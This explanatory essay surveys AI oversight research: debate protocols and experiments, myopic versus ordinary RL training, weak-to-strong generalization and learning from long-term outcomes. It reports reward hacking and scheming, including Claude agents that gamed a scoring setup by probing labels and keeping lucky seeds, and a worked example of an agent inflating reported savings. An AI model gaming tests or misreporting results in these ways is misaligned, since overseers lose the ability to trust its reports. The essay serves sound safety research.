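In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim and commits to calling Bob's probability too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice's reward grows with the size of Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly. In each round, Bob's new probabilities are also checked for consistency with his previous ones.

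Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts. Exactly one part is false, but neither she nor Bob, the other debater, knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that one of them must be false. Alice can pick a part that is probably true and call Bob's estimate too low, but it is only 0.1 too low, so she gains little. If she hides the flaw among ten more parts in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01. Under the older rules, she would usually have won by waiting for Bob to challenge a true part.

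The weakness of this arrangement is that Bob can also cast slight doubt on every part of a true argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a true argument to be stable. Suppose the answer to each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being changed. The argument is ρ-stable if, however those changes are correlated,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

An argument is more robust when ρ is smaller. For example, if a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

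A long plan can be much less stable. If it has 20 steps and all of them must succeed, ρ is 20, because a 5 per cent chance of failure at each step could add up to certain failure. If a plan needs only one of three suppliers to deliver, and all three would, ρ is 1. So the protocol favours plans with backups over plans in which every step must succeed. The number of debates needed before the training signal becomes useful also grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, ρᵈ is 64 when ρ is 4 and 8,000 when ρ is 20.

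Stability is needed only for true arguments to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob with a moderate amount of extra computing power can, on average, match a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable. So the protocol will reject some good plans because nobody can defend them with a stable argument, but it gives Alice no advantage from making a bad plan confusing. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which undermined its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error and joined as authors in the July 2026 revision.

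The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. It constructs him with a procedure that requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can run it. The theorem also assumes that the human's verdict in the last round is correct. If the last question is whether a factory will open on time next spring, Bob's probability is compared with the judge's opinion, not with whether the factory opens on time.

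*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules and strengthens the guarantee for the same class of problems. Bob may now either choose a sub-claim to pursue or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when in truth most don't. At most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't, and Bob has about a 26 per cent chance of finding one of those by picking at random. If she says that 50 of 99 support it, she could be wrong about only one, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that her argument is too sensitive, because a single error would overturn the majority.

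With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, Bob catches a lie in at least one of every 64 debates on average, and he would catch it at least once in 200 independent debates about 96 per cent of the time. Honesty is now each side's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To handle less stable plans, researchers would need a further assumption about how people judge.

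### When debate helped a weaker judge

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the picture and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a third program that saw only those pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 per cent with six chosen by the debaters. When the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, so this was an unusually favourable test.

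Later researchers used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Human judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. The judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and they got 94 per cent of those right.

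Debate helped partly because debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't otherwise read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and longer debates were no better than short ones.

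Two papers from 2026 explain some of these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the strong model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

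| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

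Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet with a critic's help it became much better at judging solutions from a model that solved five in eight. An overseer needs this kind of help if the agent is to outperform him. Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

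Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, the errors that would reinforce bad behavior in an agent. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening objection. Removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference, which fits poorly with the theory, in which debate's power comes from many rounds of argument. But the theory concerns problems too large for the judge to take in, and these judges could see the whole problem.

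*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. After debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, not a significant change.

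The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would give 50 per cent. Judges who start at 41 per cent would gain about 9 points on average if the debate just confused them into guessing, whereas the consultancy group could not have improved that way. When the second question was about a related subject, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but a change that size could easily be due to chance. Among the protocols with several judges, confidence-weighted voting did best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

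AI judges benefited less reliably. When they weren't prompted to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also let groups of similar AI judges discuss their verdicts. Minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the members who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more varied groups.

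### Stronger agents, training and forecasts

An overseer who can supervise today's agent may not be able to supervise its successor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal strength, measured by Elo ratings. It estimates how often a weaker system would succeed in overseeing one rated 400 points higher, allowing for a chain in which each trusted system oversees a stronger one. By the usual Elo formula, a player with that advantage wins about ten games in eleven. Debate succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time, against 13.5 per cent for the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent for spotting hidden flaws in code and 9.4 per cent for a war game. All these rates fell as the systems became stronger. Even with debate, an overseer that fails almost half the time is a poor safeguard. The estimates also extrapolate from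 particular games and from models that are now old.

Most of these experiments did not train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, so they show whether debate helps a judge but not what an agent would learn from the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does train on the verdicts. One model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge model decides. Carro and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that training with debate produces less reward hacking than standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model scores answers without a debate. An opponent evidently makes the judge harder to fool, but debaters can still learn to exploit it. The paper cites work from the same year in which debaters trained against a weaker judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

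All the debate experiments with figures above used questions whose answers the researchers could check immediately, by looking at the digit, rereading the passage, running the code, comparing the puzzle with its solution or consulting the scientific record. No judge in these experiments had to choose between actions whose results would arrive weeks later, or approve the first step of a long plan.

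The closest evidence on forecasts comes from *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), in which AI models reviewed each other's predictions. Accuracy improved significantly when three different leading models did this, but not when the three were copies of the same model. This wasn't a debate in Irving's sense, because there was no weaker judge and no model won or lost. Still, the result raises a doubt about the usual practice of using two copies of one model as debaters. Copies are evenly matched, as the theory calls for, but they are also likely to overlook the same things about the future.

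The machine-learning experiments used to test AI forecasters would allow a more direct test. Two models could debate which of two changes will improve a program more, and a weaker judge could choose before anyone tries either. Even this would not show whether debate helps with plans that take many steps.

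## Short-sighted training and long-term planning inside the agent

Amplification and debate can improve the scores an overseer gives, but they don't settle how an agent trained on those scores makes its decisions. A purchasing agent trained only on same-day scores might write emails by habit, or it might plan the whole negotiation before writing the first one. An agent has myopic cognition if it doesn't choose actions for their long-term consequences. Ngo, Shah and Demski all doubt that myopic training leads to myopic cognition, even though no score in such training depends on what happens later.

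### A reward that reproduces any approval

Part of Ngo's case is mathematical. Take any approval function M and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state that follows and a′ stands for the actions available there. If the task ends at s′, the second term is 0. Moving that term to the other side gives

M(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

This equation is the definition of the optimal action value, Q\*, with M substituted for Q\*. An ordinary RL agent that maximises the total of R therefore has the same best action in every state as a myopic agent that maximises M.

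The manager's original scores for the supplier contract make a convenient check, again with no discounting.

| Action | Approval M | Highest approval at the next step | Reward R | Best total from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reopen the terms | 3 | 10 | −7 | −7 + 10 = 3 |
| Ask for the discount | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Make the two-year offer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last column matches the approval scores, so ordinary RL also learns to reopen the terms and make the two-year offer. The reward of −7 cancels the extra £7,000 that the manager didn't foresee when he scored reopening. If renewing saved 5 instead of 2, ordinary RL with this reward would renew, just as the myopic agent did, because reopening would still total 3. The reward reproduces the overseer's blind spots, so someone who only wanted to save money wouldn't have written it.

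Ngo concludes that myopic training makes no inherent difference to whether an agent learns dangerous long-term behaviour. The equivalence behind this conclusion is correct, but it supports only a weaker claim.

R has to depend on the agent's actions as well as their outcomes. Suppose a polite email and a threatening one lead to the same contract, but the manager approves only of the polite one. A reward based on outcomes alone gives both the same total, so it can't match his approval. A reply to Ngo considered approval scores drawn at random. The formula converts these into a reward too, and the resulting random behaviour is optimal for that reward, but the agent has no particular tendency to seek power. An approval function can therefore have an equivalent reward without being as dangerous as the rewards that designers usually write.

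Two agents with the same best policy may also learn it at very different speeds. Before the ordinary RL agent has tried the two-year offer, it estimates that reopening is worth −7 + 3 = −4, so it renews. The myopic agent compares 3 with 2 and reopens straight away. Shah objects to the conversion because approval feedback already reflects how much each action contributes, and turning it into a reward makes the agent work this out again. Ngo agrees that myopic training would do better than ordinary RL on the converted reward.

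The equivalence also fails if the agent can tamper with its feedback, as Ngo points out himself, because only ordinary RL credits the earlier actions that make the tampering possible.

### Planning ahead to win today's approval

If the overseer forecasts perfectly, his approval equals Q\*. The agent then has to estimate Q\* to choose well under either training method. Estimating what an email will lead to in six weeks usually means thinking about those six weeks. Ngo argues that the same kinds of thinking will therefore score well under both methods.

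An agent may be able to rely on habit for familiar work. It could learn that the manager likes short, polite emails that mention order volumes, and never think about the supplier. In a new kind of negotiation, it would have to predict either the manager's rating or the supplier's response. The better the manager's forecasts are, the more similar these two predictions become.

An agent can think about the distant future without caring what happens then. Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. His AI system can work out a plan, but it cares only about the reward he gives for each next step it proposes. If he can recognise good steps, its best way to earn that reward is to propose steps that really lead to a billion dollars, so it plans a year ahead only to get his approval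 for the next step.

This argument applies the case for standard (a), outperforming the overseer's own efforts, to an agent that plans. It assumes that the system can't seize control of the reward. Carlsmith adds that if the system can persuade its user to reward bad plans, it will produce plans that look good but don't work, a milder failure than plans for taking over. He also thinks that a good deal of AI safety research doesn't require long-term goals, because people can check short experiments, bug reports and draft papers as they arrive.

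He accepts several reasons to remain pessimistic. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a long-term one, and developers might find it more competitive to train long-term agents directly. Developers may also lack enough control over the goals their agents end up with, which is a particular worry when training on far-sighted approval.

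Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith compares such an agent to an employee whose supervisor is very good at judging whether today's work will lead to profit, and very hard to fool. The employee could get excellent reviews by studying the supervisor, but he could do at least as well by caring about profit and not thinking about the supervisor. Same-day approval can't distinguish the two motives when both produce the same work. If training produces an agent that cares about profit, the length of the training step doesn't limit how far ahead the agent's goals extend. A manager who scores emails by their likely effect over ten years might end up with an agent that has ten-year goals, even though every score arrived within the day.

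Forecasts also shape an agent's goals less precisely than results do. In Carlsmith's example, an overseer can see that an agent's behaviour will probably make the company successful in three years, but can't tell whether it will also do a lot of harm to outsiders. Someone who waited three years could tell. Training on forecasts may therefore reward several different long-term goals equally, including dangerous ones. This is a safety disadvantage of forecasting, separate from its effect on performance. It isn't a case for ordinary RL, though, because Carlsmith suspects that training over longer periods makes long-term goals more likely. He admits that this is partly a hazy intuition.

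### Agents that only imitate

Hubinger cares more about how an agent ends up thinking than about how developers score it. He hopes for an agent whose only aim is to output what a trusted overseer would output. One such overseer is HCH, a human who can consult endless copies of himself. The overseer plans far ahead, so the agent would have to understand long-term planning thoroughly. But it would have no long-term goals of its own, and so no reason to deceive anyone to reach them.

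Critics object that predicting a planner requires planning. If the agent faithfully imitates the overseer's planning, it contains a planner, with all the dangers of one. A cruder imitation probably lacks the ability that made the overseer worth imitating. One critic added that imitating well is so demanding that an agent has to organise its own thinking strategically to do it, and is then already pursuing something besides imitation.

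Hubinger agrees that imitating a deceptive overseer would produce deception, so he proposes imitating one who isn't deceptive. He also concedes that a model wouldn't be safe to build on if all we knew was that it behaves like a trusted person. He expects that an agent that understands long-term consequences will, by default, pursue them too. He thinks an agent could understand them without pursuing them, but that the hard part is finding training that produces one. He hasn't yet shown that myopic training would.

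Even an agent that cared only about its present reward might not act short-sightedly. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode (one complete run of its task) and −10 in the next. Not pressing it resembles deception during training, in which an agent gives up reward now to gain more later. They therefore want agents that reliably press the button, and they look for reasons why a short-sighted agent might not.

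The agent might reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If it presses the button, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it ends up with 0. Alternatively, the agent might not know which step it is at. If pressing the button subtracts 10 from the reward of every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance it has passed that step will expect to lose by pressing. An agent that can't tell whether it is still in training may also behave well in case it is.

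An agent might even have the short-sighted goal of not pressing the button. Xu and Hubinger note that any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe. They don't expect such contrived goals to matter much in practice.

The other cases depend on how the agent reasons about copies of itself and about its own situation. Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", a way of making choices that ignores these considerations. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, comes close. But it does worse than other decision theories on many such problems, so an agent that used it would have a reason to rewrite itself. A commenter expects current RL methods to discourage agents from cooperating with their other selves if training includes similar situations. The commenter still worries about agents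 that are unsure whether they are in a simulation. These thought experiments don't establish how likely a trained agent is to reason this way.

### Abilities the overseer never taught

The agent's existing abilities also affect whether it can surpass standard (b), the best that the overseer can recognise. Approval can't teach it to do so, but it may already have abilities that the overseer couldn't have judged. A language model is first trained on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. A few thousand scores from the purchasing manager might then show it what kind of work he wants, and it might do that work with a skill he never rewarded.

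Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was

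share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. An exact copy of the supervisor would recover none of it.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors but sometimes more than 40 per cent when student and supervisor were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like giving approval, where they usually recovered about 10 per cent.

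The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues reduced this by adding a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

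Later researchers looked at where the improvement comes from. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes it to the student and teacher knowing different things, which lets a student that is right 60 per cent of the time learn from a teacher that is right 70 per cent of the time and reach 75. On 100 questions, for example, the student might accept 62 of the teacher's 70 correct answers and fix 13 of the 30 wrong ones. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses the process mathematically, assuming that the stronger model already learned the relevant concepts in pretraining. On this view, the supervisor draws out knowledge the model already has.

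A model might manage without a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a training method that uses no human labels. On a task where pretrained models were already far better than people, the method reached 80 per cent accuracy, the same as training on correct answers. Five human annotators averaged an estimated 60 per cent. Neither ordinary commercial training nor prompting the model with the annotators' labels drew out all of this ability. An overseer who judged no better than those annotators would be much less accurate than the agent on this task.

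This effect can disappear when the test material differs from the training material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the student then often did worse than its weak supervisors. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, beat the alternatives by more than 30 per cent on such material. A purchasing agent that goes beyond its manager's routine is in the same position, because the situations where it most needs abilities he didn't teach are ones he never scored.

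*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that, during RL, models that learned something transferable improved slowly over a long period. Those that failed reached high training rewards quickly, and their reasoning didn't support their correct answers. A rapid rise in approval may therefore be a bad sign in an agent that is supposed to surpass its overseer. To succeed, models first had to be trained on worked examples of reasoning.

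In a 2026 study from Anthropic, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better training methods. The supervisor (half a billion parameters) and student (four billion) were small Qwen models, and the main task was again to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning earlier methods. The agents took five days and cost about $18,000.

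| Experiment | Method | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks (smallest supervisor, largest student) | Plain training on the labels | about 25% |
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks (smallest supervisor, largest student) | With the confidence term | nearly 80% |
| Burns and colleagues, chatbot preferences | Plain training on the labels | about 10% |
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues, chatbot preferences | Best method tuned by people | 23% |
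| Wen, Qiu and colleagues, chatbot preferences | Best method found by Claude agents | 97% |

The 97 per cent should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so partly tuned their methods to the test. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. The best method did carry over to mathematics and programming, so its success wasn't only a product of cheating. Another of the agents' leading methods had recovered 78 per cent on the small models, but when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew.

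The students in these experiments only judged or answered single questions. The results support the idea that an agent can know more than its overseer can teach, but they don't show whether it would apply that knowledge across a long task such as a six-week negotiation.

### Whose aims the extra ability serves

The researchers in these experiments had the correct answers, so they could check whether a student that disagreed with its supervisor was right. The purchasing manager has no correct answers to check against, so if his agent starts making offers he would have rated poorly, he can't tell whether it understands the market better than he does or is pursuing some other goal.

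His earlier scores can't settle this. Suppose he can judge routine contracts but not the takeover of a rival company. One agent aims to lower the company's costs, and another to make his forecasts look good. If both write the same emails on every routine contract, they receive the same scores, so training doesn't favour either. They may still behave very differently when they negotiate the takeover.

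Burns and colleagues describe a related danger: a student model may learn to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. They warn that their experiments probably understate this danger. Their students may have learned little about how small models err, whereas future systems will have learned a great deal about how people think. Their students' pretraining data also included plenty of human-level work, and superhuman work may be harder to elicit. An agent that uses its extra ability to predict the manager's opinion will stay within standard (b) however capable it is.

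The opposite failure is an agent that follows its own idea of good work. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests its method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. A model had to judge which poems were better, and the method failed, as intended, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to the sun. A manager's wishes may be just as particular. He might refuse to pressure a small supplier his company has dealt with for decades, and an agent with an excellent general grasp of negotiation would have no way of knowing this unless someone told it.

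The confidence term has the same weakness. Reinforcing a student model's own answers over its supervisor's labels raised accuracy on most of the language tasks, because those answers were usually better than the labels. If an agent's answers differed from its overseer's because it had different goals, the term would reinforce those answers too, and the overseer might not be able to tell.

Myopic training offers little help here. It removes a reason for the agent to learn certain long-term strategies during training, but an agent that surpasses its overseer by generalising is using abilities it got elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues accept that if developers succeed in giving a model a lasting character, the model may pursue reward hacks that its RL training never encouraged.

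## What training on real long-term outcomes adds

An agent can surpass its overseer using abilities from pretraining. Training on long-term outcomes can also teach it new strategies, including good ones that the overseer would have rejected in advance. How far a myopic agent falls short of standard (c), the level that ordinary RL would reach, depends on how many such strategies exist and whether training on outcomes would find them.

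### Move 37 and the special case of Go

AlphaGo's move 37 is the usual example of a strategy like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer thinks a conventional move wins 50 per cent of the time and move 37 wins 40 per cent. One-step training on his approval teaches the program to play the conventional move. If move 37 really wins 55 per cent of the time, ordinary RL can discover this by playing, even if nobody knows why the move is good. After 10,000 games with each move, the difference in win rates should be about 5 points, with a standard error of 0.7, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

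Training on real outcomes is unusually easy in Go, because a program can play thousands of games against itself. Barak and Edelman add in their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, that games allow few legal moves and that a program can return to an earlier position and try something else. A purchasing department has none of these advantages. If it tries a bold opening on 40 suppliers and a conventional one on another 40, it waits six weeks for results with a standard error of about 11 points, too large to reliably detect a 5-point difference. It also can't undo an opening that offended a supplier.

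A further difficulty, Barak and Edelman argue, is that the learning signal from a reward at the end of a task may shrink exponentially with the task's length, because any step can lead to a dead end. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, about 60 per cent of attempts avoid a dead end for ten steps, but fewer than 1 per cent do for a hundred. An agent that almost never succeeds learns very little about how to succeed. Approval avoids this problem because the agent gets a score at every step.

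The reward in Go is also exactly what people want, so a strange move that wins more games is a good move. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward may be wrong, an incomprehensible strategy could score highly either because it is a good strategy people never discovered, or because it took the agent into unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer measures what people want. They don't think people can generally tell which explanation is true, or even notice that they need to ask. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that ordinary RL can find strategies people have missed, but weak evidence that people would want the strategies it found in a purchasing office.

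### Agents that learn from outcomes outside board games

Training on outcomes also works on some tasks that look more like office work. In *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 language models on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, completed 5.0 per cent of the shopping tasks before this training and 75.0 per cent after it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much newer Google model, completed 49.2 per cent without training on the task. The small model evidently learned things about this shop that a stronger model's general ability didn't supply. But researchers can run the simulated shop as often as they like, which is also the main advantage of training on Go.

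The results also depended on how training divided credit among actions. GRPO, a common method, compares the outcomes of several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, it gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so it also reinforces any pointless detour in a successful attempt. Han and colleagues gave each action its own credit. They compared the attempt's outcome with those of other attempts that had reached the same screen in similar circumstances, then added how much the attempt's prospects had improved over the next two steps.

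| Task | Model size (parameters) | Same credit for every action | Separate credit for each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 1.5 billion | 75.3% | 96.9% |
| Household tasks | 7 billion | 82.0% | 97.4% |
| Online shopping | 1.5 billion | 56.5% | 75.0% |
| Online shopping | 7 billion | 72.9% | 79.4% |

The last column shows results for the better of the method's two versions, and the column before it is derived from the gains Han and colleagues report.

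Ngo conceded that his case for ordinary RL would weaken if it turned out to be bad at tracing results back to actions. The table suggests that the crudest way of tracing them wastes a lot of information. Han and colleagues' remedy didn't require an overseer's forecasts, because it calculated all the credit afterwards from what had happened in the attempts. Their method therefore improves outcome-based training and removes part of the advantage that approval gets from scoring every step. It was tested on small models and tasks of at most 50 steps, so the evidence doesn't show how well it would work on a six-week negotiation.

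*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, found that a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers across the field respond by producing feedback on individual steps. It warns that the step-level signals used for training may rest on the same assumptions about progress as those used for evaluation. If the purchasing manager trains his agent on his own idea of a good opening email, then evaluates it by the same idea, he won't discover that the idea is wrong. He could discover this from the price in the signed contract. Real outcomes can therefore be a useful check on a myopic agent even if the company never trains on them, provided that the agent hasn't tampered with the record.

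### Step scores that ordinary RL adds together

Feedback on individual steps has a longer history in mathematics. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for training models to solve word problems, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied it further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Mathematics suits this kind of feedback because a person can check each step against the ones before it. This takes much less foresight than judging the first email of a negotiation.

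Scoring each step doesn't make training myopic. If mᵢ is the score for step i, the two kinds of training credit the action at that step with different amounts:

- ordinary RL: mᵢ + γmᵢ₊₁ + γ²mᵢ₊₂ + …
- myopic training: mᵢ

Suppose the manager gives an honest opening email 1 point and an edit to the savings spreadsheet 0. Six weeks later, he gives the final report 3 points if the savings are real and 8 if the edit has inflated them. Without discounting, ordinary RL credits the honest email with 4 points (1 + 3) and the edit with 8 (0 + 8), so it teaches the agent to edit the spreadsheet. Myopic training counts only the immediate points, 1 for the email and 0 for the edit, so it teaches the agent to send the email. In the MONA experiments, both kinds of agent received the same step scores, and only ordinary RL led to multi-step reward hacking.

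Adding up far-sighted scores can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose the manager gives every email 10 points because each one keeps a £10,000 saving possible. Closing the deal in two emails earns 20 points and taking five earns 50, so ordinary RL teaches the agent to drag out the negotiation. The manager can avoid this by scoring only how much each email improves the company's prospects, since those improvements add up to the saving. Myopic training works with either kind of score because it never adds scores together.

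### Crediting a few real steps

Farquhar and colleagues use the name M-step myopia for training with a fixed horizon of M steps, where approval stands in for everything later, much as in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Counting the present step as the first, and leaving out discounting, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value of

rᴵ(1) + rᴵ(2) + … + rᴵ(M) + rᴬ

where rᴵ(1) is the immediate reward at the present step and rᴬ is approval for what the agent does at the last step counted.

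If the purchasing agent sends one email a week and M is 3, the manager waits until the third email to make his forecast. By then he has seen some of the supplier's replies, so he has less to predict. But the agent can now gain from anything it does in the first two weeks that makes him more optimistic in the third.

When M is above 1, the agent's incentives can also extend beyond M steps. The second email is trained on weeks two to four, so its content may reflect rewards in week four. That content then affects the value of the first email, although training never credits the first email with week four directly. Farquhar and colleagues think the effects are hard to predict but probably less harmful than those of directly optimising over the longer period.

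A longer horizon can also lower the reward. In the MONA paper's toy problem, the one-step agent ends with a total reward of 91 and the two-step agent with −91. The agent makes a single choice between an upper and a lower path, each with three steps. The following step rewards are illustrative, but they produce the same choices and totals.

| Path | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total after one step | Total after two steps | Total after three steps |
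|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead prefers 1 to −1, and one that looks two steps ahead prefers 9 to −9. An agent that looks all three steps ahead chooses the upper path, as the one-step agent does. A company might make the two-step agent's mistake by accepting a cheap offer from a failing supplier. The offer looks better every month until deliveries stop.

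The two-step agent chooses the wrong path because its training signal contains no information about the third step. It would take the upper path if the overseer forecast that the third step was worth over 18 points more there than on the lower path. The true difference is 200, so even a very rough forecast would be enough. A designer who extends the horizon still needs some foresight from the overseer, particularly if costs or benefits arrive just after the cut-off.

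### Whether an unpredictable world limits long-term planning

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems would gain much from long-term planning. They compare AI systems that plan long-term strategies with people assisted by short-horizon AI, such as systems that write software or design bridges. People can judge such work on its own merits, but nobody can confidently judge a company's ten-year strategy until the company has carried it out.

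Their argument starts from weather forecasting, where sophisticated models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage shrinks with longer forecasts and eventually disappears. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence helps most over fairly short periods. People could then use AI for short-term work and lose little by setting long-term strategy themselves.

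As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, though the executives earned three times as much. If processing information were the key to long-term decisions, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

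Barak and Edelman also contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it will improve something people can measure, such as market share. The chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks to it, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through a huge number of possible replies. An agent trained on approval resembles the adviser, while ordinary RL could produce either. If they are right, a myopic agent would lose a lot of performance in Go but not much in business.

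Critics disputed nearly every step of this argument. They said that weather keeps returning to its seasonal averages but wealth and technology accumulate, so a planner can aim for more of both without predicting every fluctuation. Barak and Edelman's side answered that simple rules predict such trends about as well as complicated ones. Critics also replied that a single test score gives little information about abilities near the top of the range, and that some chief executives do consistently better than others. They added that most companies might choose long-horizon AI even if its advantage were small, equivalent to only 50 per cent more computing power.

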